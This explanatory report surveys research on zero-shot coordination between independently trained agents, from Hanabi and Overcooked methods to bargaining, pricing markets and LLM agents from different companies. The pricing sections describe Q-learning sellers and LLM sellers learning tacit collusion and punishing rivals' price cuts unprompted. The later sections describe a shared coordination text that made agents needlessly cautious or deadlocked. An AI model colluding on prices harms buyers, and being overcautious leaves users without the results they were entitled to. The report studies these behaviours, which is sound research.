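Developers can relabel the same training partners to get more conventions from them. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, first tested this in a two-round game with ten equally good levers, where players earn 1 each time they choose the same lever. Each training partner always pulls one particular lever, and together the partners use only five of the ten.

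An ordinary agent learns to guess one of those five levers in the first round and then copy its partner. It averages 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 in training. When the test includes partners for all ten levers, it averages 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, because it never learned to copy the other five. If the developer randomly relabels the levers before each training game, the agent learns to copy any lever and averages 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 in both training and testing.

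In Other-Play, both agents are learning, so the same relabelling makes them give up arbitrary conventions. Hammond and colleagues train the agent with frozen partners that keep their conventions, so it learns to recognize and follow those conventions.

In Hanabi, relabelling the colors of six training partners raised the agents' average score with unfamiliar partners trained with the same method from 13.09 to 15.40. It also made the agents give fewer color hints, since an unfamiliar partner might misread them. This lowered their scores with off-belief agents, which depend on literal color hints. Becoming more compatible with some unfamiliar partners can therefore make an agent less compatible with others.

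Relabelling can't produce conventions that differ in substance. Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, instead rewarded the members of a population for behaving differently from one another. They trained the population together with a common partner b, which becomes the final agent. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) gives the objective, which in this report's notation is to maximize

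J(b, b) + wD(π₁, …, πₙ) + Σᵢ[J(b, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ, πᵢ)].

The J terms reward the final agent for playing well with its own copy and with every member of the population, and reward each member for playing well with its own copy. D measures how much the members' courses of play differ, and w sets how much that difference counts. For two members, D ranges from 0, when they always play the same way, to one bit, when they never produce the same course of play.

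In Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, Lupu and colleagues started from Other-Play agents that averaged 23.65 in cross-play. Agents trained with an ordinary pool of Other-Play partners averaged 23.66, and adding the diversity reward raised this to 24.09. The pool helped only when training made its members more varied, though the starting score left little room for improvement.

The diversity reward can also encourage differences that don't matter. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) gives the example of cooks who take different routes to do the same job. The measure counts them as diverse because their courses of play differ, even though they may work together without difficulty.

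### One partner in many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had suggested training one agent in many kitchens, which might force even self-play agents to learn more general ways of coordinating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tried this on a large scale in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. They trained agents only in self-play, but in kitchens drawn from up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ possible layouts.

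The first experiment used a small grid game in which two agents earn a reward while they stand on different green squares. When the squares stayed in fixed positions, self-play agents learned something like "red goes up, blue goes down", which failed with a partner from a run that had learned the opposite. Agents trained with a frozen population did better with new partners on the same grid but failed when the squares moved. Agents trained on varied grids scored 0.931 with new partners on a grid they had never seen, close to the 0.955 that a perfectly adaptive agent would get.

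Another version had two pairs of squares, and the agents could use either. The score with strangers on the original grid then fell to 0.404. This was still higher than the 0.251 for agents trained with a population, but Jha and colleagues are wrong to call the drop slight. Part of the drop may have occurred because the task was harder to learn. Even so, varying the tasks did not solve the problem of choosing among several good equilibria.

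In one Overcooked experiment, agents trained without seeing the five original kitchens and were then tested there in pairs from different seeds. They averaged 130.5 and outscored agents that had trained in those kitchens by self-play or with a frozen population. In 100 other new kitchens, the population-trained agents scored 0. Extra training in a single kitchen improved an agent's cross-play there but made it worse in new kitchens.

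Eighty people then played with the agents in two of the original kitchens. Agents trained in many kitchens scored higher than fictitious co-play agents but lower than agents trained by E3T, a method that adds randomness to the training partner and teaches the agent to predict the partner's actions. The E3T agents had trained in the test kitchens. People still rated the agents trained in many kitchens higher. These agents collided with them least often and seemed more adaptable.

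The researchers think these agents learned a general norm of avoiding collisions. This is plausible because getting out of the way helps in almost any kitchen, while "use the left pot" stops being useful when the pots move. In one kitchen, ordinary self-play agents followed a fixed route and seemed to use at most one pot, while agents trained in many kitchens moved around more and spent time near both pots.

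Training in varied kitchens doesn't remove every arbitrary convention, though. A rule such as "always circulate clockwise" could work in many of them. Jha and colleagues rotated some kitchens by 90 degrees, but a rotation doesn't turn clockwise into counterclockwise. Their kitchens also had no hidden recipe, so the results don't show whether this training would prevent the private signals that appeared in Overcooked V2.

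### Finding out what a partner can do

Agents trained with frozen partners learn to follow, because their partners never change convention. If a new partner begins with a poor convention but knows a better one, such an agent will probably adopt the poor one. The *ConventionPlay* method, published in October 2026, trains an agent to check whether the partner can do better:

1. Train 30 to 40 self-play agents with different seeds and compute their cross-play matrix.
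2. Group agents whose rows are similar. In the four-run matrix in the first section, runs A and B have identical rows, and so do C and D, which gives two conventions.
3. Train a set of adaptive partners, each with agents from only some of the groups. One might learn to follow the first and fourth conventions but no others.
4. Train the final agent with both the fixed and the adaptive partners.

The final agent learns to try a high-reward convention and see whether its partner follows. If the partner doesn't, the agent tries another or accepts the partner's convention.

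Grouping the agents also shows which conventions self-play finds most often. In a test with four equally good conventions, one could be carried out with any of six actions and the others with only one or two. Most self-play runs found the six-action convention. Giving the four conventions equal weight in training improved scores by up to 40% with test partners that were equally likely to use any of them. Equal weighting may suit partners with unknown habits, but agents that other developers train by self-play would probably favor the six-action convention too.

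The main tests used three games. In the first, agents try to choose the same one of eight actions over 20 rounds. In the second, they meet at one of six landmarks, and in the third, they assemble an object by one of five processes. The table shows scores as a percentage of the best possible score with each partner, for versions of the games in which each convention has a different reward. Each adaptive partner could follow only some of the conventions.

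| Game | Fixed partners: fictitious co-play | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: fictitious co-play | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 95 | 86 | 39 | 81 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 87 | 97 | 75 | 91 |
| Assembling an object | 53 | 63 | 18 | 67 |

The researchers estimate that this testing reduces the reward with fixed partners by 0–5%. In the matching game, the loss is nine percentage points on the table's measure, which weights partners with low-reward conventions and other partners equally. With a partner committed to the worst convention, ConventionPlay agents tried something else for three to six of the 20 rounds, while agents trained with most other methods settled within three.

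The large gains came with adaptive partners built by the same procedure as the training partners. With hand-written adaptive partners, ConventionPlay reached 51% in the matching game, compared with 49% for fictitious co-play. Its advantage in the assembly game remained large. Using a second technique to group the agents reduced the assembly score with the adaptive partners in the table from 67% to 40%.

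The method works only if the original population contains the conventions and cross-play scores separate them clearly. The researchers also told the program how many conventions to look for. This is feasible with five to eight known conventions, but much harder when conventions overlap or nobody has listed them.

### When both agents adapt

Two fixed policies can coordinate immediately if their developers used compatible training rules. An agent trained with off-belief learning, for example, doesn't need to learn its partner's habits during the game. But a fixed policy can't adopt an unfamiliar convention, and some Overcooked V2 layouts have no fixed policy that works with every partner. Adaptive agents can learn what a partner does, but this takes time and is harder when the partner is also changing.

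The left-or-right game from the first section, played for ten rounds, illustrates the problem. Agents get 1 for matching and −1 otherwise, and each adaptive agent chooses at random in the first round. After that, a "copier" repeats its partner's last choice. A "half-switcher" keeps its choice after a match and switches with probability one half after a mismatch.

| Pair | Average total score |
|---|---|
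| Two fixed agents from different runs | 0 |
| Fixed agent and copier | 9 |
| Two copiers | 0 |
| Fixed agent and half-switcher | 8 |
| Two half-switchers | 8 |

The copier is the best possible partner for a fixed agent. But if two copiers choose different sides in the first round, they both keep switching and never match. Two half-switchers eventually match because, after each mismatch, there is an even chance that exactly one of them will switch. Half-switchers score one point less than copiers with fixed partners, but they can coordinate with each other.

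ConventionPlay's assembly game produced a similar failure. Agents trained by SyKLRBR, which uses a hierarchy of increasingly sophisticated partners, reached 89% of the best possible score with fixed partners but only 9% with adaptive ones, even when all the conventions gave the same reward. The researchers call this a "co-adaptation deadlock", in which each agent repeats harmless actions while waiting for the other to commit.

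ConventionPlay agents avoid much of this waiting by taking the lead. But none of the three kinds of test partner was another ConventionPlay agent, so the results don't show what happens when both agents try to lead. Two companies could prevent a deadlock by agreeing, for example, that the agent that arrives first will lead, but that agreement would itself be a convention they had to share.

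## Experiments where interests differ: bargaining, repeated dilemmas and pricing

In the games of the last three sections, all the agents shared one score, so none had a reason to prefer one equally good convention to another. Agents that work for different owners often do. For example, two companies whose agents negotiate with each other may both want a deal, but each wants terms that favor itself.

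### Two ideas of a fair split

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied what they call bargaining problems. These are games with several efficient equilibria, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off, and in which the players prefer different ones. In a small example, Row and Column each choose B or S:

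| | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both players choose B, their total payoff is 5, compared with 4 if both choose S, but the worse-off player gets 1 instead of 2. A developer who wants the highest total will therefore train agents to play B, and one who wants to protect the worse-off player will train them to play S. Choosing between B and S by tossing a coin that both players can see gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximizes the product of their payoffs, another standard from bargaining theory. Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when developers have separately trained agents on incompatible principles like these.

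Suppose Row's developer wants the highest total payoff and Column's wants to protect the worse-off player. Row plays B, Column plays S, and both get 0. If the developers swap principles, Row plays S and Column plays B. Each agent is now aiming for the outcome that favors the other, so neither is being greedy, but both still get 0.

Adjusting to the population may not help either. If half of all agents play B, Row expects 2 from B and 1 from S, so Row chooses B. Column expects 0.5 from B and 1 from S, so Column chooses S. If everyone adjusts at once, every pair therefore gets 0. The same thing happens whenever the share playing B is between one third and two thirds.

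Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms that usually produce cooperation. One, LOLA, takes the partner's learning into account. The other works out a joint plan that maximizes a chosen measure of welfare, then punishes partners who depart from it. In two games with a single obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate training runs generally cooperated. In two bargaining games, scores fell a little when the agents followed the same principle and steeply when they followed different ones.

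LOLA agents are given no explicit principle of fairness, yet separate LOLA runs of a repeated B–S game settled on different equilibria, and agents from different runs failed when paired with each other. Two developers can therefore end up with incompatible agents even if they have no disagreement.

In the other bargaining game, two agents move around a grid and collect coins. They get the highest total by always collecting certain coins together, but this benefits one agent more. A more equal plan lets the disadvantaged agent sometimes take a coin alone. The table shows scores for agents trained with the second algorithm. A score of 1 is the best possible result under one of the two principles.

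| First agent's principle | Partner: highest total | Partner: more equal | Partner: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| More equal | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Disagreement ruined the score in one seating and did almost no harm in the other, probably because an agent that wants the highest total treats its partner's solo coins as cheating and punishes them. In the reverse seating, the disadvantaged agent never takes a solo coin, so its partner has nothing to punish.

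An agent that accepts either principle switches when it detects that its partner is following the other one. This avoids most of the damage, but unlike in the left-or-right game, the agent that switches can end up with less than it would get from its favorite outcome. A flexible Row that meets a Column committed to S gets 2 instead of 4. Each developer therefore gains by committing its agent to its favorite outcome, as long as the other developers' agents stay flexible. If every developer does this, they all get 0.

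In some runs meant to maximize the total payoff in the B–S game, the agents learned the 2–2 outcome instead, and the researchers discarded those runs. A company that didn't check for this could release an agent that follows a principle nobody chose. The experiments also assumed that each agent knew its partner's payoffs, which real negotiators often try to hide.

### Repeated dilemmas and the starting mix

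In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, defecting is better for each player whatever the other does. When the same players meet repeatedly, they can respond to earlier moves, which creates many equilibria, from constant defection to full cooperation.

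A population's starting mix of strategies can affect which of these it reaches. Suppose each game lasts ten rounds and there are three strategies. One always cooperates, one always defects, and the third, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. The table shows the total score of the strategy on the left.

| | Tit-for-tat | Always defect | Always cooperate |
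|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 10 | 50 |
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 |

In a population of only tit-for-tat players and defectors, tit-for-tat earns more over ten rounds once its share is above 1/17, or about 6%. With three rounds, the threshold rises to one third.

The starting mix has a less obvious effect when some players cooperate unconditionally, because defectors exploit them. For example, suppose half the players in each of two populations defect. The first population also has 10% tit-for-tat players and 40% unconditional cooperators, and the second has 5% and 45%. Under the replicator dynamic described earlier, defectors multiply in both at first. In the first population, the share of tit-for-tat players falls only to 7.7% before the defectors run out of cooperators to exploit. Tit-for-tat then takes over, and the average score,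 which had dropped from 21 to about 10, climbs to 30. In the second population, too few tit-for-tat players are left by then, and everyone ends up defecting.

McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, simulated a much wider range of strategies. Each of 1,000 learners started with random probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round. The games lasted 10,000 rounds on average. After each game, the learners adjusted these probabilities in the direction that would have raised their own payoff.

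When learners stayed in fixed pairs, most pairs ended up defecting, a few reached full cooperation, and the average payoff was only slightly above 1 per round. Because these learners used exact gradients, their random starting strategies determined which pairs cooperated, with almost no role for later chance.

When the same number of learners changed partners at random before every learning step, the average payoff fell at first and then rose to 3, with the population ending at full cooperation. In a variant where taking turns to defect pays best, large populations learned to take turns. Changing partners can therefore remove the path dependence that fixed pairs show, at least in these games. Small groups didn't reliably reach the best outcome, and McAvoy and colleagues found no simple rule for how large a group must be to do so.

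They treat the distribution of starting strategies as part of the learning rule. Both distributions they tried covered the whole range of strategies and gave similar results. The example with 5% tit-for-tat players shows why a narrower starting mix might give different results. By this definition, two companies that use the same update method but start from differently pre-trained models would be using different learning rules.

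### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Competing sellers face a repeated dilemma. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market in which two sellers each pay 1 for every unit they sell. Under the paper's demand formula, each earns about 0.22 per period when both charge the competitive price of 1.47, the equilibrium if they meet only once. When both charge 1.92, close to the price a monopolist would charge, each earns about 0.34. But if one cuts its price to 1.65, it earns 0.41 and the other earns 0.20.

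The sellers were Q-learning agents that could choose among 15 prices and remember both sellers' prices from the previous period. Each kept 3,375 estimates, one for the long-run value of each price after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices. They chose prices at random at first and gradually explored less. Training stopped when neither seller's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 periods.

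Across 1,000 sessions with identical settings, the sellers' profits ended, on average, 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The sellers could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller responded by cutting its own price, for example from a shared 1.78 to about 1.54. Both then returned gradually to the old price, usually within five to seven periods. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Sellers without memory, which can't punish, learned to price almost competitively.

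Both sellers settled on the same constant price in 28% of sessions and on two different constant prices in 37%. In the rest, prices moved in a repeating cycle. When the sellers settled on the same price, it was nearly always between 1.62 and 1.97, and no single price accounted for more than a fifth of these sessions. The punishments also varied. The researchers conclude that the form of coordination "depends on the specific history of their interactions."

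This is mostly sensitivity to chance. Every session began with the same table of estimates, and only the opening prices and the later random choices differed. The opening prices can have little effect, because the sellers then choose almost at random for thousands of periods. The starting estimates also have some effect. When they were based on a rival that always charged the competitive price, the average profit gain was lower, but still above 70%.

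Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, attribute the variety of outcomes to the sellers' ability to punish each other for price cuts, which can make many different prices stable. They contrast this with the race among trading firms to react fastest to price changes. A trading firm can't punish a rival for being fast, so every such market moves towards the highest speed that technology allows.

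### Why learning might favor collusion

The simulations don't explain why learning leads to high prices when competitive pricing is also an equilibrium. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, published in October 2026, explains this for one family of learning rules. These rules work like Yang and Wu's, in which agents explore less when they earn more, so learning selects the equilibrium with the highest payoff for the worst-off agent.

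In the paper's model of collusion, firms choose how much to produce and see a noisy record of past output. A firm's recall is the number of past periods its strategy can take into account. To see why recall matters, suppose there is no noise, two firms have no costs, and the price is 12 minus their total output.

| Output of the two firms | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
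| 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 and 18 |
| 4 and 3 | 5 | 20 and 15 |

Producing 4 each is the competitive equilibrium. The firms would rather produce 3 each, but then either could gain 2 by switching to 4. Suppose they produce 3 until one of them deviates, and then produce 4 for as long as they recall the deviation. With a recall of one period, a firm that deviates gains 2 now and loses 2 in the next period, so the threat doesn't deter it. With a recall of two periods, it loses 2 twice, so cooperation is an equilibrium if each firm values next period's profit at more than about 62% of this period's.

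Longer recall can't lower the profit that the learning rule selects for the worst-off firm, apart from small approximation errors, because firms can always ignore the extra period and every earlier equilibrium remains available. The paper also proves that if recall is long enough, the firms are patient enough and the record is accurate enough, the learning settings can be chosen so that every long-run outcome is collusive. Even the least profitable firm then earns more than the lowest profit in the competitive equilibrium. If the firms are identical, profits can come close to the monopoly level.

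The paper calls collusion "inevitable" under these conditions, but the conditions are demanding. All the firms must use this kind of rule, know the structure of the market, and learn in synchronized stages with repeated restarts. Like the earlier long-run theorems, this one doesn't show how soon collusion would appear, and it doesn't cover Q-learning.

The same theory applies to the earlier B–S game, where the rule selects the 2–2 outcome because its lowest payoff is higher. As with the opera and football fans, changing one player's exploration formula can change which outcome is selected. If Row's formula used only a quarter of Row's payoff, the rule would select 4–1 instead.

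### Changing partners after training

Companies are unlikely to train their pricing agents together. Calvano and colleagues therefore took sellers that had finished training and paired them with sellers from other sessions. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. The re-paired sellers kept learning but no longer explored, and the gain recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. When the researchers also turned exploration back on, the gain returned to its original level.

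Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested re-paired sellers with and without further learning. With fixed policies, the sellers earned about the competitive profit on average, and collusion didn't recover however long they played. When they continued to learn, they eventually restored a fairly high level of collusion. Pairing sellers that had trained against a rival with different costs lowered the measure of collusion by an average of 72%.

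Two sellers that learned to charge the same high price with different partners can still fail to coordinate when paired with each other, because they may have learned different conventions for sustaining that price. Eschenbaum and colleagues compared pairs that had reached the same price and found that they punished price cuts differently. Some pairs returned to the high price after any disturbance, while others could get stuck at lower prices. A seller that learned to expect a quick return might treat a new partner's slower return as another price cut.

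Calvano and colleagues call the recovery quite rapid, but Eschenbaum and colleagues consider relearning too slow to be practical in most markets. Calvano and colleagues plot the recovery over 40,000 periods, which would take about four and a half months if prices changed every five minutes. Relearning would matter more where prices change many times a second, or if companies used algorithms that learn faster than Q-learning.

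This failure to coordinate hurts the sellers but helps their customers. If both prices in Calvano and colleagues' market fall from 1.92 to 1.47, the two sellers together lose about 0.23 per period, while buyers gain about 0.39 by the standard measure of consumer surplus for this kind of demand. A high cross-play score is therefore not always good for the public.

It may also be possible to design sellers that keep prices high with rivals they did not train with. Eschenbaum and colleagues let each seller see only its own last price, not its rival's, so it had less information from which to learn habits that suited only one rival. In markets with higher costs, these sellers learned to charge high prices and earned almost the same with new rivals as with those from training.

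These high prices may not count as collusion in the strict sense, since a seller that can't see its rival's price can't directly punish a price cut. Letting the re-paired sellers continue to learn also lowered their profits, which suggests that they hadn't been playing best replies. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) likewise reports seemingly collusive prices among algorithms that don't consider competitors' prices, though buyers face the same high prices whether or not the sellers are colluding.

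Companies could reach this result without sharing prices or strategies, as long as they agreed on what their algorithms may observe and how to train them. Zero-shot coordination allows a similar arrangement. Eschenbaum and colleagues suggest that competition authorities should look for this kind of coordination on algorithm design.

### Sellers built on different models

In all these tests, the re-paired sellers still used the same learning algorithm. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is especially common in real pricing software. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) finds that asymmetric pricing technology can increase collusion, so differences between sellers' algorithms don't guarantee competition.

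*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek models in a market with four sellers. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as its settings allowed, so stronger models might behave differently. In each of 200 periods, every model saw the last 20 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and a short note it had written to itself. The models couldn't communicate, and their instructions didn't mention coordination. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times.

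When all four sellers used the same model, the results depended strongly on which model. Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none of it because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled, so their failure to coordinate didn't help buyers.

Mixing models didn't reliably restore competition. Lee found no significant difference in collusion between the mixed markets as a whole and markets with a single model. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than expected from the single-model results, and markets that included Claude were less so. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. No market with two or more GPT sellers settled.

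These results are consistent with the breakdown among re-paired Q-learning sellers with fixed policies. The language models had no earlier pricing partner to adapt to, and they could adjust to their rivals throughout the game. In that respect they were more like the sellers that kept learning after a change of partner, though they needed far fewer periods.

Sellers in mixed markets didn't share the gains equally. Gemini opened with the highest prices and did the most to keep the market's prices up, but it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek. Its rivals charged a few cents less, and once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. DeepSeek, which colluded much less when it played with copies of itself, earned the most.

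## Tests of language-model agents from different developers

The language models in Lee's markets had 200 periods to adjust to one another, whereas agents in zero-shot coordination have to succeed at their first meeting. Language models may have an advantage over self-play agents here because they all learn from human writing, but this helps only if different models draw the same conclusion from that writing.

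### What takes the place of the seed

A company usually serves many customers with the same network, so two agents built on one model have identical weights. They can still behave differently because the software picks each word at random, using probabilities the model computes, and because their instructions may differ in wording or language. Agents from different companies also differ in their training. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. Later training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems.

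Researchers can test some of these differences separately. If they give one model the same prompt twice, only the random choice of words differs. Rewording or translating the prompt tests the effect of wording or language. Switching models changes everything about the training at once, so outsiders can't tell which part mattered.

Models from different companies have a lot in common. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists some likely reasons: overlapping web text, the same basic network design, the same next-word objective and similar later training. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares the answers of more than 70 models to open-ended questions and reports that they were often strikingly similar, sometimes sharing long passages word for word. But two models that write nearly the same essay about signalling could still assign different meanings to a particular light, and that difference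 can decide their score in a coordination game.

### Do models find the same focal points?

A more direct test is to ask models to match a partner's answer. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) used 28 multiple-choice questions that other researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The instructions were either to just pick an answer, to guess what another participant would pick, or to try to match a partner.

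Their measure is the probability that two randomly drawn players choose the same answer, multiplied by the number of possible answers. Suppose ten players face three options, and six choose the first, three the second and one the third. Of the 90 ordered pairs of players, 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 36 match. The probability is therefore 0.4, and the measure is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Random choice would give an average of 1.

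The main comparison used seven models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. When told only to pick an option, the models agreed with one another more than people did, probably because people have different favorites. When the aim was to match a partner, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. On the Nottingham questions, the models tended to choose options that were central in some way, while people also used cultural cues.

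More reasoning didn't help the agents agree. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then used a rule such as taking the first option in the list. The researchers had shuffled the lists, so two agents that followed this rule would often choose different answers. Agreement rose to the human level or above when the prompt asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans. Models from the same family also agreed with each other much more than models in a mixed group did.

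### Two codes that both seem natural

Hayler and colleagues tested newer models in nine very small games, each designed around one difficulty, such as breaking a tie or choosing a safe option. Text agents read a description of the game and chose their moves one at a time, while code agents wrote a program for both seats in a single response. The researchers explained cross-play in the prompts and told the agents to maximize their score in it.

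One of the games was Cat and Dog, in which Alice can reveal the animal to Bob for a certain payoff of 5 or signal it with a light. If she signals, the payoff is 10 if Bob guesses right and −10 if he guesses wrong, so she should signal only if she is more than 75% sure he will read it correctly. Bob can leave for 0.5, so once the light is on he should guess if he is more than 52.5% sure of the animal. A mild belief that one code is more natural is enough to justify Bob's guess but not Alice's signal.

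In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that nothing inherently favored either code, but it then treated "on" for a cat as the usual pairing because an action goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 wrote that "light on = dog" was the natural convention because a light is an active warning, and its reasoning did not mention leaving. The pair lost 10.

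Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for a cat, so it coordinated well with its own copies. The text agents Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking had no code. They turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75, while two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually revealed the animal when playing Alice and left when playing Bob if they saw only a signal.

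The code agents were more consistent, but their programs often clashed. The table gives their average scores in Cat and Dog.

| Model | Program with itself | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
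| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

Each score in the third column comes from only three pairs of programs, so the differences between the lower rows mean little. The top two rows are more relevant to agents from different companies. If OpenAI or Google had tested its model's programs only against each other, it would have seen almost no gap. This kind of test, the language-model equivalent of inter-seed cross-play, can therefore miss a serious incompatibility between models from different companies.

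The programs often matched items by their order in a list. A program that puts "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off" will match "cat" with "on", but one that treats off as 0 and on as 1 will match "cat" with "off". German reverses the animals' alphabetical order, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

### When labels help and when they compete

List order can also be a very good focal point. In a game called Tiny Hanabi, the first player holds card 1 or 2 and plays A, B or C, and the second player sees that action and responds. Hayler and colleagues made a version with two equally good codes worth 10 and a safe action, B, worth 8. Methods that ignore labels have to choose the safe action. The models' programs matched 1 with A and 2 with C, and programs by different models averaged 9.53 when paired.

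In the original Tiny Hanabi, only the reverse code (2 with A and 1 with C) always earns 10, and an agent could find it from the payoffs without any focal point. But some programs followed the payoffs and others the order of the labels, and the average score between models fell to 6.48.

In another game, one lever has a payoff of 1.01 and a different lever is marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff in this game and a similar one. The agents could coordinate if they all followed the labels or all followed the payoffs, so adding labels creates a new problem of coordinating on which rule to use.

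### Renamed signals, German and identical partners

Renaming an action doesn't change the payoffs, so it shouldn't affect an agent that reasons only from the payoffs. Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" in Cat and Dog with a red light and a blue light. GPT models then revealed the animal more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think revealed it less often. Qwen3-14B also left more often as Alice, and translating the whole description into German strengthened this tendency. The words a website uses to describe a choice could therefore make two companies' agents more or less compatible.

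The researchers also told each agent that its partner was an identical copy of the same model, and the agents then revealed the animal less often. GPT-5.2 did so in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think went from revealing a dog more than 95% of the time to around 50%. A model with a stable idea of the natural code could have relied on its copy to share it, but these agents acted as if they shared a convention with their copies when they had none.

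### Shared written principles

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text about coordination, called a "coordination-friendly definition", and give it to all their agents. This text serves the same purpose as the shared learning rule in zero-shot coordination, because it states general principles without specifying a strategy for any particular game.

Their handwritten version tells agents to avoid a signalling code if an equivalent code could replace it, and to avoid assigning roles that the players could swap. With this text in the prompt, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored exactly 5 in all 16 pairings in Cat and Dog. Each pairing played only five games, but without the text many of the averages were well below 5. Examples of good coordination in three other games were much less effective.

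The same text can make agents too cautious. In a ten-round game similar to Cat and Dog, partners can work out a code in the early rounds and then earn 10 per round. Without the text, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast text agents averaged 95.8 out of 100 and pairs of GPT-5.2 agents averaged 82.7. With the text, both averaged exactly 50 because they revealed the answer every time. Off-belief agents, which ignore precedent, would also reveal it every time.

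For code agents from different companies, the text raised the average in this game from 25 to 36, which is still below the 50 that agents earn by always revealing. In the altered version of Tiny Hanabi, the text lowered the average between models from 9.53 to 7.10. The agents had a focal point that worked, but the text discouraged them from using it.

Caution can also cause deadlock. In one game, two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long, which lowers their score by 1,000. With the text, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast agents failed in 30% of games instead of 14%, because each waited for the other to go first, but their average score rose from −150 to −16. Over 50 games, a single collapse would have lowered the average by 20, so no bridge can have collapsed in the games with the text. The text replaced a few disasters with more frequent stalls, which may be an improvement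 for cars but not for software that only has to choose a file name.

Hayler and colleagues also had a language model search for a better text than the handwritten one by testing candidates on two of the games. The resulting text is about a third as long and advises agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. It helped Grok 4.1 Fast more than the handwritten text did, and gave modest gains between different models.

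### Coding agents that test and revise

Chirra and colleagues got much better results in larger games. They gave recent models their developers' own coding tools, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. In each run, the agent read a description of the game, wrote a program, tested it in self-play and revised it for up to two hours. It had no access to the internet or to programs from other runs. The final program then played without further help from the language model.

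The researchers instructed each agent to maximize its score with independently written partners and to avoid private conventions that work only when one program fills both seats. They worded these instructions differently in every run, so the agents couldn't rely on receiving identical prompts. The agents couldn't test their programs with independently written partners, so they had to judge which version would work best with such partners.

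The table shows cross-play scores in Overcooked V2, where one cook knows the recipe and the other often has to learn it. Each model's score comes from pairing programs from six separate runs. The first column of scores gives the best result among six earlier methods.

| Layout | Best earlier method | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 112 | 174 | 197 | 191 | 196 |
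| Demo Cook Wide | 62 | 162 | 193 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 46 | 129 | 130 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 83 | 133 | 130 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | 7 | 155 | 168 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | 23 | 202 | 120 | 177 | 218 |

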